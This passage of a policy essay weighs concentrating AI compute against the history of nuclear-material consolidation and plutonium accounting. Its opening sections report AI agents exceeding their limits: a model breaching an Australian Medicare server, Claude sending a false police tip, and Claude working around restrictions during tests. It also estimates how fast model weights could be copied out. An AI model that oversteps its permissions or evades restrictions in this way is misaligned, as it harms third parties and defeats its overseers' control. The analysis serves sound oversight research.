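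Still, OpenAI did send someone, and it promised money for cyber defenses and a local response team. It also offered, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia has customers, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes that developers see it as a key location for data centers because of its land and renewable energy. A country that doesn't yet host much compute can evidently have some influence over a developer that hopes to build there. The Australian government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

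### The false tip in Philadelphia

A second case helps separate the effects of distance and disclosure, because the developer and the victim were in the same country. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

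Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As with OpenAI's pause, nobody had to visit a data center to do this.

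Philadelphia waited about two months to hear from Anthropic, and Australia waited nearly three. If national borders were the main cause of delay, an American police force should have heard from an American company much sooner. But two cases can't establish much, and Anthropic may have given the false tip less attention because it was far less serious than the Medicare breach. In both cases, the developer was slow to notice what its model had done, and the victim couldn't tell from its own systems that a model was responsible.

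### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States announced in September 2026, after a summit with China, that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

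Concentration makes a channel like this easier to set up. The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, and two governments need only one line. Ten governments would need 45 lines for each to have a direct link to every other. They could also report to a central body, as countries do under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency or the affected states directly if an accident could spread radiation across a border. Governments adopted the convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster.

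The main use of a US–China channel would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and an early call could explain that it was an accident. But Washington couldn't make that call until it knew about the breach. If the developer took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, the channel would be useless for nearly three months. The channel also wouldn't have helped Australia, which isn't part of it.

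Officials in the other country also have to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and China declined. A message about an AI incident would be harder to believe than most, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway AI agent.

### Why closing one site may not be enough

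Shutting down a site doesn't stop copies of a model that are running elsewhere, and copying a model's weights can be quick. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending a copy takes

(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. To hold the copy, its new owner would need at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a few more to run it comfortably. The largest data center has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Limiting training to a few enormous sites therefore does little to limit where a stolen model can run.

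OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop its model by hand in September, which would be enough time to send five copies over such a connection. There is no sign that the model tried to copy itself, and it had only a limited means of sending data out. At 100 kilobits a second, one copy would take about five years. A strict limit on how much data can leave a site could therefore give people far more time to respond than a faster way to stop the model.

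Developers also copy weights on purpose. A popular model runs at many data centers so that users get quick answers, and anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. Suppose a model is running at 20 sites and each operator has an independent 95 percent chance of shutting it down within a day. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Having all 20 sites in one country would help, because one court could order every operator to act, but it wouldn't help with a copy in another country.

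Some of the damage can also be on other people's computers. The Medicare agent created a small test file on the Australian server, and the attack on Hugging Face involved compromised accounts at four services. Closing OpenAI's data centers wouldn't have removed the file or secured the accounts, so responders have to work with the victims as well as the developer.

### Drones in the Gulf

Concentration also affects what happens when a data center fails. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

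Amazon's cloud service, AWS, divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power and network connections. Customers who spread their work over several zones can normally keep running if one fails. In the Emirates, the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones at once, so some services that could have run without one zone stopped working. Banks and payment companies there reported disruption, and Amazon advised its customers in the Middle East to move their work to other regions.

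Keeping copies in separate buildings protected customers against a fire or a broken transformer, which seldom hits two places on the same day, but helped much less against an enemy who could choose several targets. The zones in an AWS region are within about 100 kilometers of one another, close enough for data to move between them quickly but also for one campaign to reach them all. Customers with copies in Europe or India were better protected, although a bank may be unable to keep copies abroad if its regulator requires the data to stay in the country.

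The strikes also made new sites in the region more expensive. A 100-megawatt data center costs about $3.8 billion to build and equip at American prices, so full coverage at the wartime rate of 5 percent that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite would cost

3,800 × 0.05 = $190 million,

compared with about $10 million before. An owner might insure only part of the site, but even then the increase would be large next to the small differences in returns between countries.

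These were mainly ordinary cloud data centers, and the attack didn't stop any known frontier training run. But it showed that placing American companies' chips in other countries can expose those countries to attack by America's enemies, so a plan to spread compute more evenly would also put more countries at risk.

### A software fault in Virginia

In October 2025, an outage hit AWS's largest region, in northern Virginia, without damaging any buildings. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Amazon explained the cause in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

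One program regularly made a new list of network addresses for the DynamoDB database, and three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, put the latest list into use. On the night of October 19, one copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list. This left the database's main address in the region empty, so other programs couldn't find the database.

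Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the region took more than 14 hours to recover. While the database was unreachable, the system that assigns customers' work to physical servers stopped tracking many of those servers, and the backlog then overloaded it. Servers already in use mostly kept running, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones. The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, and British banks and tax services.

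Amazon had put the second program in three zones so that it would keep working if one zone failed. But all three copies worked on the same address records, and they caused the fault by interfering with one another. Spreading a system over more buildings protects it only if the buildings don't share something that can fail. The shared part can be a set of address records, as here, or a power grid, a security update or a government.

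An oversight system could have the same weakness. If a regulator kept its chip register and emergency contacts in the same cloud region as the systems it was supposed to shut down, it could lose access to the register and contacts during the emergency. The Virginia outage interfered with the service AWS customers use to report problems, and with Signal, which responders might have used to reach one another. Control Room avoids the most dangerous version of this problem because OpenAI's research models stop when it fails, but this also means that one fault can halt all the research it covers.

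### What spreading sites does to the odds

Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of being out of action for a long time in a given year, and failures are independent. With n equal sites, the chance of losing all of them is 0.02ⁿ, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Equal sites | Chance of losing all | Chance of losing at least one | Average share of compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
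| 1 | 1 in 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 310 million | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 18% | 2% |

Spreading out the compute leaves the average loss the same but replaces a small chance of disaster with a larger chance of partial failure. That is usually better for a hospital or bank that needs the service to keep running.

The tiny numbers in the second column depend on independence, and the events in Virginia and the Gulf are reasons to doubt it. Suppose there is also a 0.5 percent chance each year, c, of something that disables every site in the country, such as a war or a government order. The chance of losing everything becomes

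c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

The chance of losing everything is about 2.5 percent with one site and 0.5 percent with ten, and building more sites in the same country doesn't lower it further. Getting below 0.5 percent requires putting some of the compute in another country. If two countries each have five sites and an independent 0.5 percent chance of a national failure, the chance of losing everything falls to about 1 in 40,000. It would be higher if one war could reach both countries, as the war with Iran reached the Emirates and Bahrain. But the chance that at least one of the two countries loses all its sites is about 1 percent.

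The third column matters most for theft and escape. If each site holds a copy of a dangerous model, a thief needs to break into only one of them. If one site has a 2 percent chance of a theft, ten equally secure sites have an 18 percent chance of at least one. To bring the total back down to 2 percent, each site's chance would have to fall to about 0.2 percent. A developer can avoid much of this added risk by keeping its most dangerous weights at one or two sites and using the others for different work. The best number of sites may therefore be different for chips and for weights.

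### Vulnerability as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the vulnerability of data centers can help keep the peace. They expect that if one country came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear of being dominated or of the AI escaping control. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as physical attacks on data centers. Because every major power knows this, none should risk a race for sole control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

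MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so a few large, visible sites are an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes putting them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and having governments explain in advance which projects they would consider intolerable. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A also rely on visible sites, but under an agreement. MAIM needs no treaty and, according to the paper, already describes the situation between the great powers.

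Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country could make a decisive advance in AI through better algorithms, which satellites could not see. Jason Ross Arnold describes this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a dangerous project because it sees too little, or attack a harmless one because it is too suspicious. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not delay a determined country for long.

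Today's distribution of compute supports their second point. If the five largest sites stopped working, about 87 percent of the world's AI compute would remain. At the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, new chips would make up the loss in under two months. A developer with most of its chips in one place would suffer much more, but that risk gives developers a reason to spread their chips across more sites, which weakens the threat.

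The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, which a country hopes never to carry out. Under MAIM, a country would have to attack first, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, to stop something that hadn't happened yet. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND question the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). If the country under attack saw the strike as the start of a war, its response might go far beyond attacking data centers.

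Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments have long deterred one another with vague red lines and incomplete intelligence. A government that is worried enough about a strike will hold back, even if it isn't certain that its rival will carry one out. That is plausible if its leader believes that the rival can see the project and would risk war over it. It is less reassuring if the project is moving quickly, because the rival would then have to choose between striking on poor evidence and waiting until it was too late.

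The Gulf strikes are evidence that a state will attack data centers during a war and that a few drones can disrupt them. They provide little evidence about whether the threat of such an attack would stop an AI project, because Iran wasn't trying to stop one. Concentrating compute in one country also makes deterrence unequal. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it has much more to lose from an exchange of sabotage, and China has more reason to start one because it is behind.

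## What moving nuclear materials to fewer sites achieved

For more than thirty years, governments have been moving weapons-usable nuclear material to fewer places. This material is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, either of which a country or a capable terrorist group could make into a bomb. Some moves closed sites within one country, and others took material from one country to another. The history therefore gives separate evidence about the effects of using fewer sites and of keeping material in fewer countries.

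### The weakest site

A site with enough material for a bomb needs guards, alarms, careful records and vetted staff, whether it has enough for one bomb or a thousand. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, argue that the number of sites matters far more to the risk of theft than the amount at each one. A building with 100 tons is about as risky as one with 10 tons, because thieves couldn't carry away even the 10. But each additional building adds managers who could make a mistake and employees with access to the material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit, says that people with legitimate access played a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage.

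Thieves who can choose their target will choose the weakest site. Suppose a country has 20 sites, and the security of each has a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. On average, the weakest of n such sites scores

100 / (n + 1),

which is about 5 for 20 sites. What happens when the government closes 15 of them depends on which ones it closes.

| Sites that keep their material | Average score of the weakest |
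|---|---|
| All 20 | 5 |
| Five chosen at random | 17 |
| The five best | 76 |
| The five worst | 5 |

The government can close three-quarters of its sites without making theft any harder if only the best-run sites agree to give up their material.

### Livermore and Oak Ridge

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Energy required its sites to defend against stronger attackers. Bunn and colleagues say that the cost led many sites to get rid of their nuclear material. By January 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons sites, was complaining that the country kept too much weapons material in too many places (NNSA 2008). Sandia National Laboratories gave up its most sensitive material the next month. The NNSA planned to have such material at only five sites by 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials'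 *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008).

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was harder to clear because it had plutonium and an active research program. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted the plutonium removed sooner, partly because there were homes and businesses nearby. A 2006 law had set a goal of clearing the national laboratories by March 1, 2012, according to the Department of Energy's inspector general.

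According to Riley's *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2013), Livermore had about 1,700 items to move, and nearly all needed treatment to make them stable enough to ship. Each receiving site had its own packaging rules. The job took five years and ended in September 2012, seven months after the law's target but two years ahead of the agency's first schedule.

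Removing the nuclear material from Livermore could save about $40 million a year in security costs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014). This matches an earlier estimate in POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) that waiting until 2012 would cost an extra $160 million, or $40 million for each of four years. But the $40 million seems to count only savings at Livermore, without subtracting the cost of moving the material or guarding it elsewhere.

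Most of the material went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Nobody knew how long it would stay there, so Livermore packed it in cans designed for long storage. South Carolina had never agreed to keep plutonium indefinitely. In 2020 the federal government agreed to pay the state $600 million because the government had failed to remove plutonium on time, though the dispute covered far more plutonium than Livermore had sent.

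Livermore's scientists still needed more nuclear material for certain experiments than the laboratory kept on site, so it trained them to work at sites in New Mexico, Nevada and Idaho. Livermore kept small amounts in six separate areas, and a committee checks every transfer to keep each area within its limit. Earlier plans would also have cleared the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico by 2022. Instead, Los Alamos received some of Livermore's material and now makes plutonium cores for warheads.

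The main store of uranium is at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Y-12 moved uranium from several older buildings into one new fortified building, which cost about $550 million and opened in 2010. The complex planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, nearly four times what Livermore expected to save in a year.

### Why Russian sites resisted

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had weapons-usable material in hundreds of buildings, many of them poorly guarded. The United States paid for better fences, locks and accounting. In 1999 it also began the Material Consolidation and Conversion program, which paid Russian institutes to send surplus civilian uranium to a few secure plants. The plants diluted it to low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor but can't be used directly in a bomb.

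By 2009 Russian plants had diluted more than 11 tons of civilian uranium, according to NNSA. That was enough for more than 400 bombs, at 25 kilograms of uranium per bomb. But few institutes gave up all their uranium, and an institute that sends away half still needs guards and can still be robbed. In 2016 Bunn and colleagues estimated that about 200 Russian buildings still held weapons-usable material.

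Russian institutes had good reasons to keep their uranium. Many used it in research reactors or in critical assemblies, small experimental reactors that scientists use to test designs. An institute that gave up its uranium could lose its experiments, and with them its funding and staff. American laboratories had the same worry, but they could also save a lot on security by giving up the material. In Russia, the state supplied many of the guards and American money paid for much of the new equipment, so an institute's director would have saved much less.

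The American security upgrades may even have weakened the case for closing sites. Russia Matters describes more than 20 years of joint work at nearly 150 sites in Russia, as well as in dozens of other countries. Making weak sites safer was the urgent task, but it also made them easier to keep open.

The Russian government did not force reactors to convert or close either. In 2010 it agreed with the United States to study converting six reactors to low-enriched uranium. Only one had converted by the time Russia suspended cooperation, and Russian specialists told Bunn and colleagues that neither conversions nor closures were a priority. Russia did consolidate its weapons industry, where the government controlled the plants directly. It cut the number of plants that assemble and dismantle warheads from four to two, and now makes uranium and plutonium weapon parts at a single site.

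### From more than 50 countries to 22

In 1994 a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs. The uranium was left over from a Soviet program to make submarine fuel. The plant had weak security, and the Kazakh government agreed to let the United States take the uranium. In a secret operation called Project Sapphire, about 30 Americans spent roughly six weeks repacking it into 448 shipping containers. Military aircraft flew the containers to Delaware, and trucks took them to Y-12. Kazakhstan received cash and aid worth roughly $25 million in return.

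Most later removals were much smaller. During the Cold War, both superpowers gave other countries research reactors and the highly enriched uranium to run them. Before the fuel can be taken back, the owner usually has to close the reactor or convert it to low-enriched uranium. Between 1978 and 2015, owners converted 65 reactors and closed more than 100.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017) reports that the United States had taken back nearly 1,200 kilograms of its own highly enriched uranium from 41 countries since 1996. Other shipments returned Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia. Bunn and colleagues report that American-supported operations removed more than four tons of material of all origins between 1996 and 2015. There were over 200 of these operations, and they removed about 20 kilograms each on average, which is less than the amount needed for one bomb.

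Four tons is about 0.3 percent of the 1,254 tons of highly enriched uranium in the world today, yet these small removals account for much of the drop in the number of countries with such material. The early figures in the table come from former senator Sam Nunn, a founder of NTI, as quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*. The counts use different thresholds.

| Date | Countries | What the count covers |
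|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 52 | Countries with weapons-usable material |
| Early 2010 | 35 | The same |
| 2012 | 32 | Only countries with 1 kilogram or more |
| March 2016 | 27 | Includes three countries with slightly less than 1 kilogram |
| 2023 and 2026 | 22 | Only countries with 1 kilogram or more |

The last figure comes from the NTI Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material. The 2023 edition ranked 22 countries with at least a kilogram of it (NTI (2023)). NTI's *What the data shows*, which presents the 2026 results, gives the same number. NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) gives 24, probably because it includes smaller amounts. Specialists also classify some countries differently. Bunn and colleagues listed Switzerland as cleared in 2016, but the 2026 index ranks it among the 22.

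People also can't count material they don't know about. The United States announced the removal of Georgia's highly enriched uranium in 1998, and most outsiders thought it was all gone until another two kilograms left the country in 2015. Venezuela wasn't publicly known to have any, but the Venezuelan, American and British governments removed some from the country in late April 2026, according to El Observador's *Por qué Venezuela llegó a tener uranio altamente enriquecido*.

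The removals have slowed sharply. Fifteen countries cleared their civilian stocks during the Nuclear Security Summits, meetings of national leaders held from 2010 to 2016. In *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, Neakrase (2026) counts only two more between the summits and Venezuela's removal. The countries that still have stocks include nine with nuclear weapons, which do not intend to send their military stocks away.

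### Three protesters at the wall

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around Y-12's new uranium store. They defaced the building and hammered on its outer wall but never got inside. Until then, Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country.

According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), guards knew at once that several alarms had sounded but didn't promptly send anyone to look. An officer inside the storage building checked with a movable camera, against the rules, and didn't notice the intruders even though they were in the picture. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who often arrived at night without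 warning.

The first officer to drive up stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call. He noticed the activists only when they walked over to surrender. He then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

A fixed camera that should have shown the break-in had been out of service for about six months. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its cameras as critical equipment, which the Energy Department required sites to start repairing within 24 hours. Y-12 gave its cameras a lower repair priority and often relied on substitutes for broken devices, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded. A senior official thought that the substitutes and frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent.

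One contractor maintained the alarms and cameras, and another employed the guards. The guards' employer raised many concerns about a new $85 million security system, but the other contractor's project manager postponed dealing with many of them. Federal officials told the inspectors that they couldn't make the contractor repair equipment as long as it had identified the problem and arranged a substitute. The officials had also heard that they should judge the contractor's results and leave the methods to the contractor.

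Federal officials rated Y-12 highly, but they used quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Officials and contractors both received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither worked out what the failures meant taken together.

Consolidation had contributed to the problem, because part of the savings came from cutting protection that the fortified building still needed. In December 2011 headquarters told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, mainly because the site's footprint had changed and it had newer technology. The guards' employer ended nightly patrols inside the site and planned to cut 70 jobs. During the building's construction, the agency had also dropped plans for an extra barrier outside. One official said the building was strong enough without it, but others blamed the budget.

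The government put one contractor in charge of both guards and equipment, added barriers and canceled the job cuts. But the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that when inspectors returned soon afterward to test the guards, an inspector saw a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. Three years after the break-in, a federal audit quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on security upgrades without meeting a requirement to manage them as one system.

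The intrusion is strong evidence that putting material in one expensive building doesn't ensure that anyone guards it well, but much weaker evidence for keeping the uranium in several buildings. The same contractors would have guarded the older buildings, with the same broken equipment and probably thinner walls. Y-12 was like a site in the 20-site example that everyone thought scored 95 but actually scored much less. Closing other sites was still worthwhile if they were worse, but it left the country more dependent on inspectors who could tell how well the remaining sites were actually guarded.

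### Moving the material

Consolidation requires transport, and material on a truck has less protection than material in a vault. The added risk usually lasts for days, while the old site stays safer as long as nobody brings material back. If a shipment had a hypothetical 0.5 percent chance of theft and the old site had a 0.1 percent chance each year, the risk avoided at the old site would equal the risk of the shipment after about five years. This assumes that the additional material doesn't make the receiving site a more likely target.

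There is no publicly known theft from any of the 200 or so American-supported removals between 1996 and 2015. That is reassuring but doesn't prove that the risk was tiny. Even if each removal had carried a 1.5 percent chance of theft, the chance of 200 without a theft would have been

0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

The record therefore makes a risk above 1.5 percent unlikely, but can't distinguish a risk of one in 200 from one in 20,000.

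A planned removal can also avoid the risks of a hurried one. Iran reportedly moved about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Neakrase points out that the new location might lack the protections of the damaged facilities, and that people with access to the material might take bribes. Ukraine had sent away its highly enriched uranium in 2012, ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion. If the uranium had stayed, fighting could have reached buildings that held bomb material.

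### How much of the improvement came from consolidation

The public record has only about 20 confirmed seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium since the early 1990s. With so few cases, several years without a seizure could easily be luck. The record is also incomplete, because in most known cases the authorities found the material before its owner had reported it missing.

Even if thefts did become rarer, it would be hard to credit consolidation, because other changes happened at the same time. The United States tightened its security rules after 2001 and helped pay for equipment at Russian sites, and Russian guards began to receive their wages regularly as the economy recovered. No government kept a comparable group of sites unchanged to see what would have happened without consolidation.

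The programs also did not focus on the places that lost the most material. According to Bunn and colleagues, nearly all confirmed thefts involved powders and other loose forms, apparently from large processing plants, where measurement errors can hide the loss of a few kilograms. No program specifically aimed to reduce the number of these plants, although several closed for other reasons. International removals came mostly from research reactors, and only 1 percent of the material removed was plutonium.

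The NTI Index can't settle the question either, because it mainly scores laws, regulations and international commitments, and its researchers don't test the guards at individual sites. A country could get full marks for requiring working cameras even if one of its most important cameras was broken.

The best evidence for consolidation is therefore that nobody can steal highly enriched uranium from a building that no longer has any. The building also needs no further spending to stay safe, whereas a guarded site becomes vulnerable again when money runs out or people lose interest. It is uncertain how much risk moved to the receiving site. If Bunn and colleagues are right that a large store is little riskier than a small one, most of the benefit is real, even though nobody can say how many thefts consolidation prevented.

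### The state that keeps the material

Consolidation within a country put nuclear material at fewer sites but kept it under the same government. When material moved between countries, it often ended up under fewer governments as well. Uranium from Kazakhstan went to Tennessee, and much of the uranium from other former Soviet countries went to Russia.

Russia and the United States now hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, according to NTI (2026). If they had equal amounts, the Herfindahl index for countries would be a little above

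2 × 0.395² ≈ 0.31.

An uneven split would make it higher. AI compute, at about 0.53, is more concentrated than that minimum.

The same two countries had the largest drops in their NTI scores between 2023 and 2026. The American score fell 10 points to 66, the largest drop by any country between editions. NTI attributes it mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence after three presidential orders in 2025. The commission regulates civilian facilities, so the drop is weak evidence about the guards at Y-12, but it shows that a government can weaken its regulator after accepting other countries' material. Russia's score fell 7 points to 47. Russia suspended international cooperation and produced about four tons of new material, roughly as much as the United States had helped remove from other countries in 20 years.

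Ukraine is the clearest example of how moving nuclear weapons to fewer sites can prevent theft without restraining the state that receives them. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The transfers meant the warheads could no longer be stolen in Ukraine, but they did not stop Russia from invading in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine might not have been able to use the warheads as a deterrent, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but transferring them gave Ukraine no new power over Russia either.

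None of these programs was designed to provide that power. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on strategic balance to restrain governments, while the later programs left each government in full control of its own weapons material, which is partly why nuclear powers could accept them. Their results are good evidence that closing poorly secured sites protects dangerous material from thieves. This supports keeping the most dangerous AI model weights in fewer places, but it gives other countries no reason to expect more control over a government that hosts most of the world's chips.

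## Why large nuclear plants are hard to safeguard, and how far chips resemble nuclear materials

Moving plutonium to fewer sites makes it harder to steal but can make it harder to account for. At a plant that processes tons of plutonium a year, measurement errors add up to far more than a bomb needs, so inspectors can't tell from the accounts alone whether the operator or its government has taken some. Very large data centers cause a similar problem, although chips differ from plutonium in ways that both help and hinder inspectors.

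### Accounting for plutonium

A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates out the plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the operator's accounts for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock.

The answer should be zero, but it is never exactly zero because powder sticks to equipment, some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. The same shortfall could come from residue in pipes or from theft.

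The IAEA wants to detect the loss of one significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg, within a month if someone takes it all at once. Its advisers recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that large plants couldn't meet this goal. Lyman (2005) revisited Miller's calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that little had changed.

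Miller's example was the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, designed to process 800 tons of used fuel a year. *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson, 2009) assumes that the fuel is 1 percent plutonium. At that concentration, the plant would handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1 percent, the standard deviation is 80 kg.

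To keep false alarms at 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 263 kg.

That is 33 significant quantities. Miller's own result was 246 kg, or just over 30, which implies that he assumed slightly less plutonium in the fuel. If someone took one significant quantity, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

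The smallest loss that inspectors can detect grows with the size of the plant. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1995) compared three sizes of plant in *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime*, assuming a 1 percent error and fuel that was 0.8 percent plutonium.

| Fuel processed in a year | Plutonium | Standard deviation | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tons | 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg |
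| 100 tons | 800 kg | 8 kg | 26 kg |
| 800 tons | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg |

The smallest plant just meets the IAEA's goal. At the largest plant, about five significant quantities could disappear unnoticed even if the instruments were five times as precise.

For a time, the IAEA dealt with this by accepting a looser standard for large plants, equal to 3.3 percent of their annual plutonium. It dropped that standard from its 1991 criteria. Lyman suspects that dropping it partly hid how little conventional accounting could detect.

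Checking the accounts more often helps. Over a month, the standard deviation in the 800-ton plant's accounts is only 5.3 kg, so inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 17 kg. But a full physical inventory takes about a week, including time to clean out the equipment, so operators can't do one every week. Instead, they can estimate the plutonium in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, a method known as near-real-time accounting. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that this would still leave uncertainties of 15 to 30 kg.

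### Four plants in place of one

Suppose four plants share the 8,000 kg equally. With a 1 percent error, each has a standard deviation of 20 kg. Independent errors partly cancel out, as they would at ten separate data centers, so the standard deviation for all four together is

20 × √4 = 40 kg,

half as much as for the single plant. If all four make the same error, for instance because they calibrated their instruments against the same faulty standard, nothing cancels out.

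| | One plant | Four plants, independent errors | Four plants, same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 80 kg | 40 kg | 80 kg |
| Detectable loss across all plants | 263 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg |

Real measurements have both random error and systematic error, which repeats from one measurement to the next. For measuring plutonium in a plant's input tank, European safeguards specialists set targets of 0.6 percent for random error and 0.3 percent for systematic error. If all four plants had the same 0.3 percent systematic error and no other error, the standard deviation of the total would be 24 kg and the detectable loss about 79 kg, and building more plants would not reduce either figure.

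It also matters whether the four plants are in the same country. A government with all four could take a little from each and hide the loss in the error of the total. If the plants were in four countries, each government could hide a loss only in the error of its own plant, so inspectors could detect a loss of 66 kg at each one. But they would have four chances a year of a false alarm, and keeping the overall rate at 5 percent would raise the detectable loss at each plant to about 78 kg. That is less than a third of the figure for the single large plant but still almost ten significant quantities.

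Reducing the figure to one significant quantity would take 33 plants, even without correcting for the extra false alarms. Each plant would need guards and give thieves another target, so the best number of sites for accounting is much larger than the best number for security.

### When the accounts didn't balance

These errors have caused problems at real plants, including a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan that had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the powder, but its instruments had an error of about 15 percent, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. The agency asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator refused until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator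 reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg in November 1996.

At the THORP reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed room. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that it took eight months for the plant's material accounts to show a problem, and another month for staff to find the leak. In 2001 the plant's operator and its European inspectors had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounts worked better than the safety instruments, several of which were broken, but they were far too slow to meet the IAEA's one-month goal for detection.

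Neither case involved theft. The plutonium turned out to be inside the plant each time, and both operators were in countries that cooperated with inspectors. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that accounting would work less well in a country that wanted to deceive inspectors, and that governments should not allow more such plants until accounting improves.

### What inspectors did at Rokkasho

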